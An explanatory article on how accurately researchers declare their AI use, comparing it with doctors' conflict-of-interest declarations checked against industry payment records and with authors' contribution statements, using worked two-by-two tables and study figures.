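# How reliable are self-declarations of AI use in research and professional work?

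## What a self-disclosure regime is, and how its accuracy can be measured

A self-disclosure regime is a rule that requires people to report their own use of AI in a piece of work. It sets the form of the report and a threshold, which separates AI use that people must declare from use they need not, such as a spelling check. Most regimes also include a penalty, though it may not be enforced. A declaration is the statement a person makes under the rule, including a statement that they used no AI. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, which writes text or code on request. Journals, conferences, courts and software projects now have such rules, nearly all of which date from 2023 or later.

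### How the rules arose

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within two months some research papers had listed it as an author. Many scientists objected, as Stokel-Walker reported in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023). The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued recommendations on January 20, 2023. That same month the Springer Nature journals, including *Nature*, adopted the principles that no LLM can be a credited author and that researchers who use one should document it in the methods or acknowledgements section (NISO, *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT*, 2023). The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals, published its position on February 13. COPE (2023) kept both rules and specified that authors must state which tool they used and how, for images and data analysis as well as for prose.

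AI tools are barred from authorship because an author has to answer for the work if it proves wrong, and a chatbot cannot. Their use therefore has to be declared elsewhere. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, now wants journals to require authors to disclose AI use at submission and describe it in both the cover letter and the paper. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, failure to declare AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

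In January 2023, *Science* barred AI-generated text, figures and images and classed violations as scientific misconduct. A group of bioethics and humanities editors called the ban too broad and perhaps impossible to enforce. On November 16, 2023, the *Science* journals began to accept AI-assisted writing from authors who declare it, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported. Since then, publishers have usually permitted AI use if authors declare it, but they keep revising the terms. Elsevier and Springer Nature both had new versions of their policies in August 2026, and *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) grades AI use by risk instead of by tool.

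Those same editors gave the fullest early account of what declarations are for. In *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023) argued that readers need warning of AI's factual errors and false citations, and that reviewers should know about an LLM as they would about any other research software. They also worried about credit, because a model can imitate a living scholar's style and ideas, and they wanted the public to be able to debate the uptake of AI, which requires some idea of how widely it is used. WAME's concern was replication. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), the May revision of its recommendations, asked authors who generate results with a chatbot to supply the full prompt, the time and date, and the tool's version.

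Each of these purposes requires something different from the record. Authors are accountable even without a declaration, because they answer for a false citation whether or not they admitted that a chatbot wrote it. Replication requires detail, but only for the papers someone wants to replicate. Counting requires little detail, but nearly everyone must declare their use, or there must be a good estimate of how many people do not. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, separated accountability from counting in 2025. Authors who used LLMs only for writing, editing or formatting did not have to declare it in the paper, and the organisers asked them to report it in a statistical survey instead.

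### The forms a declaration takes

Many journals ask authors to declare AI use as free text in the paper. Elsevier's model wording, in *Generative AI policies for journals*, has blanks for the tool and the reason, followed by a fixed assurance that the authors reviewed the content and take responsibility for it. With free text, a missing declaration is ambiguous because the authors may have used no AI, used it below the disclosure threshold, forgotten to declare it, or deliberately left it out.

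A question on the submission form removes some of that ambiguity, because the author has to answer it and a "no" is a definite statement. The JAMA Network journals have asked authors and reviewers such questions since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues). The answers go to editors, though, and need not reach readers. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes that authors tell editors about all AI use but tell readers only in proportion to the risk that AI influenced the science, so minor uses would still be disclosed only to editors.

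Conferences often use checklists. NeurIPS makes authors complete one on matters such as reproducibility and research ethics. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) separately requires them to describe any LLM or AI agent that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method.

Some declarations are promises not to use AI. *Science* authors had for years signed a licence certifying that their work was original, and in January 2023 the editors announced that "original" already excluded text written by ChatGPT. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, ICML, another machine-learning conference, had its 2026 reviewers declare in advance which of two AI policies they would follow.

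Lawyers appearing before Judge Brantley Starr sign the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, promising either that generative AI will draft no part of a filing or that a human will check whatever it drafts. The same signature covers both cases, so even if every lawyer signed truthfully, the court would not know from the certificates how many had used AI.

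Software projects can attach the declaration to each commit, a recorded change to the source code. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a commit made with AI assistance should carry the label "Assisted-by: LLM". The stated purpose is to track AI's evolving role in development. The label used to name the agent and the model version. A July 2026 patch on the Linux kernel mailing list shortened this to "LLM", so the record can still show whether a developer used AI, but no longer which one.

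### Whether, how much, and for what

A declaration can be wrong about whether someone used AI, how much, or for what. Suppose an author has a chatbot draft the discussion section and then declares that it was used to improve readability. The declaration correctly reports that AI was used but misleads about how much and for what. Elsevier's two blanks leave no obvious place to state how much AI was used, and a yes-or-no question leaves no place for quantity or purpose, which is Aldawsari's main complaint. Where journals do ask about purpose, the answers lean towards harmless uses. Half of the AI declarations that Perlis and colleagues studied gave language and editing as the reason, and 8.2% gave content generation and drafting. Those figures may be accurate, or authors may be readier to admit to editing with AI than to drafting with it, and the declarations alone cannot show which.

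Even whether an author has any AI use to declare depends on the threshold. An earlier Springer policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from declaration, but the publisher's current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* requires authors to declare it. An author who polishes a manuscript with ChatGPT and doesn't declare it would have complied with the old rule but breaks the new one. A policy change can therefore suddenly increase the number of people who should declare AI use, even if nobody changes how they work.

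### The two-by-two table

Once the threshold is fixed, every paper falls into one of four cells, depending on whether its AI use exceeded the threshold and whether AI use was declared. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 papers involved AI use above the threshold, and 48 of those 600 included a declaration. None of the other papers included one.

| | Declared | Not declared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 48 | 552 | 600 |
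| Did not use AI | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The declaration rate, D, is the share of all papers that declare AI use, here 48 out of 1,000, or 4.8%. The reporting rate, s, is the share of actual users who declare it, here 48 out of 600, or 8%. A low reporting rate is called under-declaration. Journals can calculate D from their own files but not s, because they do not know how many actual users there are.

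Two other quantities connect D and s. Let U be the true share of users (here 60%) and f the share of non-users who declare AI use anyway (here zero). Declared papers come either from users who declare or from non-users who declare, so

D = U·s + (1 − U)·f

and, solved for the reporting rate,

s = [D − (1 − U)·f] / U.

A non-user can easily declare AI use, for example by copying a stock statement from their last paper or mentioning a grammar checker that falls below the threshold. Kaebnick and colleagues advised "when in doubt, disclose", which is sensible for transparency but raises f. In the example, if 2% of the 400 non-users declared, D would be 5.6%, and dividing D by U without accounting for f would give a reporting rate of 9.3% instead of 8%. This error is small, but it grows quickly when AI use is rare. If U were 5%, with s and f still at 8% and 2%, D would be 2.3% and the same division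 would give a reporting rate of 46%.

The table also shows how weak a missing declaration is as evidence that a paper did not use AI. Of the 952 papers without a declaration, 552 (58%) used AI. The rate across all papers is 60%, so a missing declaration lowers the estimated probability of AI use by two percentage points.

The hardest quantity to estimate is U, the share of papers that involved AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts declared AI use, and compared this with earlier estimates of use between 28% and 76%. If f is zero, the lower estimate implies a reporting rate of about 20% and the higher one 7.5%. Either way, most users did not declare their use, if the estimates apply to these manuscripts. They may not, because the surveys cited in the paper asked researchers about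 their general use of AI, whereas a declaration concerns one paper. If 60% of researchers use AI, but only on half of their papers, U for single-author papers is 30%. Co-authorship raises U. Manuscripts in the BMJ study had between eight and nine authors on average, according to an earlier conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues). If each of eight authors independently had a 20% chance of using AI on the paper, 83% of papers would involve some AI, and the person filling in the form might not know about it.

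Trends in D are ambiguous in the same way. Perlis and colleagues found that declared use at 13 JAMA Network journals rose from 1.6% of manuscripts in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. If f is zero, this rise is equally consistent with actual use growing from 20% to about 53% at a constant reporting rate of 8%, and with the reporting rate growing from 2.7% to 7% while actual use stayed at 60%.

### Reference standards

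Finding U or s takes a reference standard: an independent record or measurement against which to check the declarations. There are five main kinds.

| Reference standard | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party records, such as databases of industry payments to doctors | Facts a person left out, from a source that person does not control | Anything the third party does not record; AI use has no public register of this kind |
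| Repeated reports, from the same person twice or from several co-authors | Contradictions, so that at least one report must be wrong | Errors or omissions common to all the reports |
| Text detection, either of single documents or across a large collection | Which texts resemble AI output, or roughly what share of a collection AI touched | AI use that leaves no trace in the prose, such as help with ideas or analysis |
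| Planted markers, such as hidden instructions in a file that change an AI tool's output | That someone gave this file to an AI tool | Use by people who spotted the marker, or who never gave the tool the file |
| Activity logs | When and how heavily someone used a particular tool | Use of other tools, and how much of the output survived into the finished work |

Planted markers come closest to proving AI use in an individual case. In 2026 ICML acted on such evidence, rejecting 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had broken its AI rules (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). Logs may provide the most information, but their independence depends on who keeps them. Elsevier tells authors to save prompts, outputs and drafts and to produce them if editors ask, so authors decide what goes into the file.

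A reference standard has its own errors, which are counted in the table as if they were authors' behaviour. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector over 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025, and searched the acknowledgements for declared use of an LLM in the writing.

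| | Declared | Not declared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as more than 10% AI text | 6 | 189 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 7,047 | 7,056 |
| Total | 15 | 7,236 | 7,251 |

The detector's results give a reporting rate of 6 out of 195 flagged articles, or 3.1%. Another nine authors declared AI use that the detector did not flag, probably because they used AI for less than a tenth of the text or because the detector missed it. False positives affect the reporting rate more. Before generative AI tools became popular, the detector flagged between 0 and 2.2% of articles a month. If 1% of all the articles were falsely flagged, about 70 of the 195 would be false positives and the reporting rate would rise to nearly 5%. At 2.2%, about 160 would be false positives and the rate would rise to around 17%.

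## Conflict-of-interest declarations checked against payment records

Anyone who publishes medical research or speaks at a medical meeting usually has to declare financial conflicts of interest, meaning money, travel, shares or other benefits from companies whose products the work might affect. As with AI use, the person making the declaration knows the truth and may have a reason to withhold it. In the United States, however, companies also have to report what they paid doctors, so researchers can compare the declarations with the companies' reports and calculate how often payments are declared.

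### How the comparison works

Open Payments is a public database run since 2013 by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US public health insurance agency. Makers and distributors of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors, nurse practitioners, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026) lists three categories: research payments, ownership stakes, and "general payments" such as meals, gifts, travel and speaking fees. For 2026, the reporting threshold is $13.82 for a single payment, but smaller payments also count once a recipient's total for the year passes $138.13 (CMS, *Data Collection*). For 2025, companies reported 17.07 million payments worth $14.67 billion, according to CMS.

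Companies submit each year's records by the end of the following March. Doctors then have about six weeks to review the entries under their names and dispute errors, though they don't have to, and CMS publishes the data by June 30. Enforcement is also light. For 2024, 1,798 companies and purchasing groups reported, and CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) lists four completed audits, nine warning letters and no fines. The database therefore has errors, but a company has little reason to make its errors match whatever a doctor later leaves out of a paper.

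A study that compares the two accounts is called a concordance study. The researchers choose a set of papers or talks, list the authors, and find each one in the database by name, speciality and place of work. They decide how far back to look and which payments count, and then check whether each author's declaration mentions them. El-Rayess, Khamis and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments' databases*, arrange the results in a two-by-two table much like the one for AI use:

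| | Company reported a payment | Company reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor declared it | a | b |
| Doctor did not declare it | c | d |

The reporting rate is a / (a + c). Cell b holds payments that doctors declared but the database lacks, so b / (a + b) is the share of declared payments missing from the database. In the seven studies that calculated it by company, this share ran from 23.1% to 85.4%. Some of the gap may be payments the database was never meant to cover, such as those from foreign sponsors. Still, if companies miss payments that doctors declare, they presumably also miss some that doctors leave out, and these fall into cell d, where the doctor looks honest.

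### Orthopaedic surgeons and their reasons

*Accuracy of conflict-of-interest disclosures reported by physicians* (Okike, Kocher and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study, predates Open Payments. It compared the 2007 payments to surgeons published by five makers of artificial hips and knees with the surgeons' declarations for the 2008 meeting of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The surgeons had declared 245 of 344 payments (71.2%). They declared 79.3% (165 of 208) of payments directly related to their presentations, 50.0% (16 of 32) of indirectly related payments and 49.2% (29 of 59) of unrelated ones. They were also more likely to declare payments above $10,000, and payments made to them personally instead of to a company or organisation.

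Okike and colleagues then asked the surgeons with undeclared payments why they had left them out, and 36 replied (39.6%). Fourteen said the payment was unrelated to their presentation, and five had misunderstood the rules. Four had declared the payment, but the meeting's programme omitted it. Three had relied on a co-author who never passed on the requirements, two had forgotten, and one thought the sum too small. No surgeon is reported to have admitted wanting to hide a payment, but few people would admit that in a survey, and six in ten did not reply.

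Irrelevance cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 99 payments that went undeclared, 43 were directly related to the surgeon's own presentation.

### Why the percentage depends on what is counted

Later studies produced much worse figures. Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues (2021) gathered 40 studies, 38 from the United States and two from Denmark, for *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians*, a systematic review in *BMJ Open*. They pooled the results separately for each unit of analysis.

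| Unit counted | Share with something undeclared | Range across studies | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author on one paper | 93% | 71–100% | 4 |
| Article | 81% | 54–98% | 10 |
| Single payment | 79% | 71–89% | 3 |
| Author, across all their papers | 66% | 8–99% | 23 |
| Money | 33% | 2–77% | 9 |

A single doctor's record can yield nearly all of these numbers. Suppose a surgeon receives one consulting fee of $50,000 and ten lunches worth $20 each, and declares only the fee. The surgeon has left out 10 of 11 payments, or 91%, but only $200 of $50,200, or 0.4% of the money. When counting authors, most studies would class this surgeon as discrepant, because one missing payment is enough. Three of the 40 studies required an author to have got everything wrong. When counting articles, one forgotten lunch by any co-author makes the whole paper discrepant. If five authors of a paper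 all received payments, and each had an independent 30% chance of leaving something out, 83% of such papers would contain an omission.

Food, drink and travel were among the items doctors most often failed to declare. Five of the six studies that looked at the size of payments found that smaller sums went undeclared more often.

The pooled averages are rough even for a given unit. Between 94% and 99% of the variation among studies came from real differences between them, not from chance, so the 66% average for authors doesn't describe any particular journal or speciality. The studies had different rules on whether a meal counted and how large a payment had to be. Taheri and colleagues also suspected that researchers who find many discrepancies publish more readily than those who find few. The review classes Okike's study as one that counted payments, but Okike found only 28.8% undeclared,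 far outside the 71–89% range in the payment row. Either the pool omits that study or it includes the result the wrong way round, as 71.2%, the share the surgeons did declare.

The most important difference between studies is whether they count every payment or only those related to the work. El-Rayess and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and suggested that some may have overstated under-declaration because they ignored whether payments were related to the work and did not check what the journal's policy required, though they found no evidence of how often this had happened. Two of the reviewed studies calculated rates both ways. In a sports-medicine journal, Boddapati and colleagues found discrepancies for 82.9% of authors when they counted all payments and 25.3% when they counted only relevant ones. Luce and Jackman found that 105 of 166 plastic-surgery articles had an undeclared payment,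 but only 10 had a relevant one. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, which covers drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, counted only relevant payments. Of 116 authors who had received any, 76.7% declared them all and 12.9% declared none.

Counting authors who declared some but not all of their payments also inflates the totals. The median study in El-Rayess's review found discrepancies for 81.2% of authors, but only 43.4% had declared none of their payments. Just three of the 27 studies met all seven of the review's quality criteria.

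Taheri and colleagues object that doctors are poor judges of which payments are relevant. In the nine studies that classified undeclared payments by relevance, a median of 45% were directly or indirectly related to the work. The range was 6% to 99%, so the median is a weak guide to any one setting, but the objection still holds. When doctors have to declare only relevant payments, the person with the conflict decides what is relevant.

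The two reviews partly answer different questions. An undeclared lunch from an unrelated company should not count against doctors when the question is whether they broke the rules, but it should count as a gap when the question is whether declarations give a complete record of industry money in medicine. Because the rules require little disclosure, a study can find both good compliance and a very incomplete record.

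### The same author, declaring and not declaring

Whistleblower complaints can also serve as a reference standard. Kesselheim, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Conflict of Interest Reporting by Authors Involved in Promotion of Off-Label Drug Use*, used complaints alleging that drug companies had promoted drugs for uses the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved. The complaints named 91 doctors and scientists whom the companies had allegedly paid to help. Of these, 39 later published 404 articles related to the drugs.

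Only 62 of the 404 articles (15%) disclosed the author's financial relationship with the company. Among the other 342, 43% had no declaration, 4% denied any conflict, 40% declared something but did not mention the company, and 13% named the company without conveying the author's personal tie to it. One complaint alleged that AstraZeneca had paid an author $134,000 to help market an antipsychotic for children. In a related drug trial, the only support declared for that author was a government research grant.

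These figures are probably at the bad end of the range, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledged. They had selected people whom whistleblowers had linked to allegedly illegal marketing. No court had tested the allegations, because companies nearly always settle such cases.

Variation within individual authors is more useful for judging declaration systems in general. Of the 20 authors with more than five related articles, 12 made an adequate declaration at least once. Four of the six most prolific declared in about a third of their papers. An author who meant to conceal a payment would be unlikely to declare it in one paper and omit it from the next, because anyone could compare the two. Kesselheim and colleagues partly blamed journals, whose requirements and definitions differed.

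Chimonas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked journal articles by a subset of the orthopaedic surgeons against the same 2007 payment lists. About half of the related articles included a declaration, whereas surgeons had declared 75% of the related payments at the meeting. Of 27 surgeons, nine never mentioned the company and 14 mentioned it in some articles but not in others. The strength of a journal's written policy made no measurable difference to disclosure.

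### The surgical meetings of 2023 and 2024

The most recent evidence comes from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), which has put more effort into declarations than most medical societies. Speakers at its annual meeting must show their conflicts of interest on their second slide. In *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025) checked declarations at the 2023 meeting against Open Payments for authors who had received more than $10,000 from industry in the previous two years. Their follow-up, *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (2026), added the 2024 meeting and concluded that 88% of authors had declared appropriately.

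That figure is correct but easy to misread. Here are the numbers for both meetings, with the lower row filled in by subtraction:

| | Declared a conflict | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received more than $10,000 | 83 | 82 | 165 |
| Received less, or nothing | 41 | 477 | 518 |
| Total | 124 | 559 | 683 |

The 88% counts everyone except the 82 authors who received large payments and declared none, so it includes 518 who had no large payment to declare. Of the 165 who did, about 50% declared any. Nearly half of the authors who declared left out at least one company that had paid them. The median large payment was $37,500, and undeclared payments were about as large on average as declared ones. One author who declared nothing had received more than $868,000.

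Compliance figures will be high whenever most people have nothing to declare. If only 5% of authors used AI and none of them declared it, 95% of declarations would still be correct.

Errors in the database could account for a few of the 82. Madan, one of the paper's three authors, is listed in Open Payments as receiving money that probably went to someone with the same name, and has never had the record corrected. But misattribution would have to be very common to explain half of all large payments.

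Without payment records, researchers can only count how many speakers declared something. For *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference*, Faggion (2026) watched the recorded talks from a European meeting on gum disease held in May 2025. Speakers declared a conflict in 19.6% of talks, declared that they had none in 30.1%, and made no declaration in 48.5%. The median declaration lasted seven seconds. It is unknown whether the speakers who made no declaration had received any money, just as a missing AI declaration leaves it unknown whether someone used AI.

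### Whether public records made declarations better

A doctor who knows that payments are public might be expected to declare them more carefully. The evidence for this is thin.

*Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* (Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues, 2022) found inconsistencies for 35% of authors at the 2019 meeting of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, whose members Okike studied, down from 39% in 2014. The study defined an inconsistency as something that a surgeon declared and the database lacked, which is cell b of the table above. A surgeon who had received half a million dollars and declared nothing would therefore have counted as consistent, and the inconsistency rate among authors who declared nothing was zero. The decline since 2014 may only mean that companies were reporting more completely.

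Disclosure at SAGES improved, but not clearly because of Open Payments. Declarations tripled between 2011 and 2013, after the society set up a conflict-of-interest task force and before the database published any data. Lois and colleagues later found that agreement with Open Payments improved between 2018 and 2020, as the society kept adding reminders and guidance. The 2023 and 2024 meetings did not differ. The earlier studies used different groups of speakers and a lower payment threshold, so the 50% reporting rate does not prove that disclosure got worse again.

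The results for medical guidelines are less encouraging. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, cites a study of 270 US doctors who wrote guidelines published in 2020, seven years after companies began recording payments for the database. Of the 72 (26.7%) who had made accurate declarations, 68 had declared no conflict and only four had declared one. Another 101 had declared no conflict despite receiving industry payments. The study probably counted a declaration as inaccurate if it omitted even one industry-paid meal, which would explain part of the gap between this result and the SAGES one.

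None of these studies measures the same kind of declaration in the same way before and after the database opened. In the closest comparison, surgeons declared 79.3% of directly related payments in 2008, and 76.7% of authors in the bowel-disease study declared all their relevant payments. The first figure is a share of payments and the second a share of authors, but they don't suggest a large improvement.

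One likely reason is that journals and societies seldom check declarations. El-Rayess and colleagues cite a survey in which 17% of clinical journals reported having any procedure for verifying conflicts of interest, and they often used it only after a reviewer or reader had raised a concern. Chhabra and colleagues found matching declarations to payment records so laborious that they did not recommend it to medical societies. A doctor who leaves out a payment therefore runs a small risk of being caught, even though the record is easy to look up online.

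### How far the comparison with AI use holds

Several features of payment declarations carry over to AI use, including that people judge for themselves what is relevant. The surgeons' most common reason for not declaring a payment was that it was unrelated to their presentation, and an author who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph can just as easily decide that this is unrelated to the science. AI rules are newer and change more often than payment rules, so confusion about what to declare is probably greater.

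The incentives are also alike. A declared payment invites readers to discount the findings, and declared AI use may make them wonder who did the work. In both cases, the person deciding whether to declare is the one whose work readers may doubt. Three of the 36 surgeons blamed a co-author who had handled the paperwork, and AI declarations on papers with many authors could go wrong in the same way.

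AI use should in some respects be easier to declare than conflicts of interest. An author has to remember only what happened while writing one paper, whereas many medical journals ask about three years of dealings with any relevant company. It is also easier to judge whether a tool contributed to the paper than whether a speaking fee from two years ago might have influenced it.

The largest difference from payments is that nobody else reports AI use. AI vendors hold usage records that could in principle be used to check declarations, but no vendor publishes a list of papers written with its model. An author who omits AI use therefore doesn't have to worry that a database entry will contradict the declaration. This is a reason to expect lower reporting rates for AI use than for payments. The rough estimates for BMJ manuscripts, between 7.5% and 20%, are well below the 50% at the surgical meetings,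 though the two are only loosely comparable.

A payment is also a discrete event with a date, a payer and a recipient, so researchers can count payments and mostly agree on the count. Kesselheim and Wang independently judged whether each of 528 articles was related to the drug in question, and agreed on 98% of them. AI use has no such natural unit. One paper may involve hundreds of prompts from several authors, along with a search engine that automatically summarises its results with AI. Researchers have to decide what counts as one instance of AI use before they can calculate what share went undeclared.

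Finally, payments can be compared by their dollar value. CMS can set a reporting threshold of $13.82, and Taheri and colleagues could show that doctors had declared about two-thirds of the money even though two-thirds of the doctors had left something out. The number of words or prompts is a poor substitute for dollars, because a thousand prompts about formatting may matter less than one that suggested the main hypothesis. So even an accurate reporting rate for AI use would not show whether the missing declarations were mostly for minor uses or major ones.

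## Contribution statements and contributor-role taxonomies

Many journals publish a statement of who did what on each paper. Like an AI declaration, it describes how people did the work, and one author usually writes it for the whole team. No outside database records who did what, so researchers have mostly tested these statements by asking the same people again or asking their co-authors.

### Why journals ask who did what

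An author list puts names in order but doesn't explain what each person contributed. It may omit ghost authors, who did substantial work, or include guest authors (also called gift or honorary authors), who are credited for work they didn't do. In 1997 Rennie and colleagues proposed that papers describe each person's tasks, and a few biomedical journals soon adopted the idea (Li, Zhang and Larivière, 2023, *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems*). The open-access publisher Public Library of Science (PLOS) has used such statements since its journals began in 2003.

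Journals at first had their own lists of tasks, such as PLOS's five main ones, which included "Performed the experiments" and "Wrote the paper". In 2012 Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, led a workshop to develop a common list, which became the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) in 2015. Its fourteen roles are conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. One person can have several roles, and roles can be left unfilled. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO) made CRediT a US standard in 2022. According to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026), about 850,000 of the 2024 publications in one large database included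 CRediT roles, or 22.5% of those with available full text.

The corresponding author, who deals with the journal, or a senior author often decides what a contribution statement says about everyone else. Patterson and Cohen (2007), writing for PLOS in *"Simple Rules for Editors"?*, held the corresponding author responsible for getting it right. One PLOS journal, *PLoS Medicine*, also asked every author by e-mail to confirm their own contribution, and made no final decision on a paper until all had replied.

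### Asking the same authors twice

The *Croatian Medical Journal* ran the most direct test of contribution statements, on articles submitted between July 2001 and December 2002. It asked each corresponding author to fill in, for all the authors, a form listing 11 possible contributions. Four to six weeks later, it sent a blank copy to each author, including the corresponding author. The final sample was 201 articles with 919 authors, none of whom knew the journal's decision on their paper until all the forms were back.

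In 140 of the 201 cases (69.7%), corresponding authors described their own work differently the second time. This figure overstates how inconsistent they were, because it counts a form as changed if any of its 11 answers changed. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of changing, 69% of forms would contain a change. Only 4.0% of corresponding authors changed their answer about conceiving and designing the study, but 20.4% changed it about drafting the article and 22.9% about providing study materials or patients.

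If an author either did or did not draft the article, one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Since 20.4% of authors gave conflicting answers about drafting, at least 10% of all the answers about drafting were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because comparing the two answers doesn't detect authors who gave the same wrong answer twice.

Corresponding authors also disagreed with 498 of 718 co-authors (69.4%) about at least one of the co-author's contributions, and co-authors generally claimed more than the corresponding author had credited to them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) required every author to have worked on the study itself, helped to write or revise the article, and approved the final version. According to the corresponding authors, 28.4% of co-authors met all three criteria, compared with 40.5% according to the co-authors themselves.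 There was no outside record to show which account was more accurate.

The researchers suspected that authors had adjusted their answers to look good, since people should remember writing a paper and are under pressure to publish. That probably explains some of the co-authors' claims, but it doesn't explain the corresponding authors' changes very well, because they had the same reason to look good both times. In 64 of the 201 articles, corresponding authors gave answers that disqualified every author, including themselves. Few people would do that on purpose, especially on a form that opened by explaining the criteria. Carelessness and vague categories are more likely causes. For example, someone who commented on two paragraphs might reasonably tick "critical revision" one month and leave it blank the next.

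Honest error on this scale would still explain only a small part of the under-declaration of AI use. If every AI user meant to declare it and a fifth failed to by mistake, the reporting rate would be 80%, far above the rough estimates for BMJ manuscripts. Errors could be more common for AI, because a corresponding author is less likely to know whether a colleague used a chatbot than who ran the experiments. But they would have to be several times more common to explain the low estimates.

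### How the form changes the answers

Marušić and colleagues (2006) randomly gave authors at the same journal different forms to describe their contributions. They then counted as honorary anyone whose answers did not meet the ICMJE criteria. *Author contributions to ecological publications* reports the results:

| Form | Honorary authors | Articles with an honorary author |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist showing which contributions met the criteria | 19% | 33% |
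| Open-ended question | 55% | 83% |
| General categories | 63% | 69% |

Authors received the forms at random, so the three groups had probably done similar work. Yet the share of people who appeared not to deserve authorship differed threefold between groups. The checklist probably prompted authors to tick whatever the journal required, so its lower figure is not necessarily the most accurate.

Surveys of honorary authorship have the same problem. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled 15 surveys in which 5,111 researchers described their co-authors' contributions, and found that 51% of the results failed the ICMJE criteria. Changing the form alone can move the figure from 19% to 63%, so the 51% partly reflects how the questions were asked.

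A form can be useful even if it isn't an accurate record. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, introduced an authorship form that brought problems to light in a third of manuscripts under development. It may have prevented six gift authorships and one ghost authorship, according to *A simple form could prevent authorship issues in Cochrane manuscripts*. The form prompted teams to discuss authorship while they could still change the author list.

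The categories matter as well as the format. PLOS replaced its list of five tasks with CRediT in 2016, and Li and colleagues compared 122,170 *PLOS ONE* articles from before the switch with 76,295 from after it. Authors used most categories similarly under both systems, but not those for writing and resources. In earlier work that Li and colleagues review, men were more likely than women to be credited with writing the paper under the old list. CRediT separates drafting from reviewing and editing, and under it women were more likely to have written the first draft and men more likely to have reviewed and edited. The old category hid this difference, and a single "writing" category for AI would likewise fail to distinguish a model that drafted the paper from one that corrected its punctuation.

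### Author order and traces in the files

*Authorship and contribution disclosures* (Sauermann and Haeussler, 2017) compared the contribution statements in more than 12,000 articles with author order. According to the University of Passau's *Whose name comes first?*, the two often did not match, and guessing contributions from author order became riskier as teams grew. The comparison does not test whether the statements were accurate, because author order is not a record of who did what either.

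Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* explains that contribution statements recorded the type of work each person did but little about how much they did or how important it was. Of two people listed under "analysis", one might have spent a year on it and the other an afternoon. Of ten prominent journals, two offered a template and only one required authors to specify their level of contribution. In a survey of more than 6,000 corresponding authors, only a minority found the statements more useful than author order.

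*Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025) identified likely writers by the macros, or shorthand commands, that authors define in LaTeX, a typesetting system many scientists use to write papers. The study looked for macros that each author had used in earlier papers. One paper by two authors contained eight macros from one author's past work and 40 from the other's, so the method assigned them one-sixth and five-sixths of the writing.

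Pei and colleagues compared their method with 469 self-reported contributions in four journals. Of the authors whom the method identified as writers, 87% were also credited with writing in the contribution statements. The method identified 71% of all the authors credited with writing. This agreement is encouraging, but if a statement credits nearly everyone with writing, even random guesses will mostly match it. Mismatches are also hard to interpret, because they could come from an author who wrote part of a paper without credit or from one whose macros a colleague had copied.

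Pei and colleagues also used editing histories from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, which come closer to a true reference standard. The histories covered only 14 author records from two papers, and the team used them to check the macro method (rank correlation 0.6), not the contribution statements.

Even complete agreement among authors would not prove a statement true. If a company's ghostwriter drafted a paper, every listed author could fill in the form separately and leave the ghostwriter out, and all the forms would match. They would also match if a team had agreed not to mention its use of ChatGPT.

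### Role lists for AI

CRediT has no way to record AI use. An author who directs a model to write the analysis code can truthfully claim the software role, and readers of the statement would not know that a model was involved. Several groups have therefore created similar role lists for AI.

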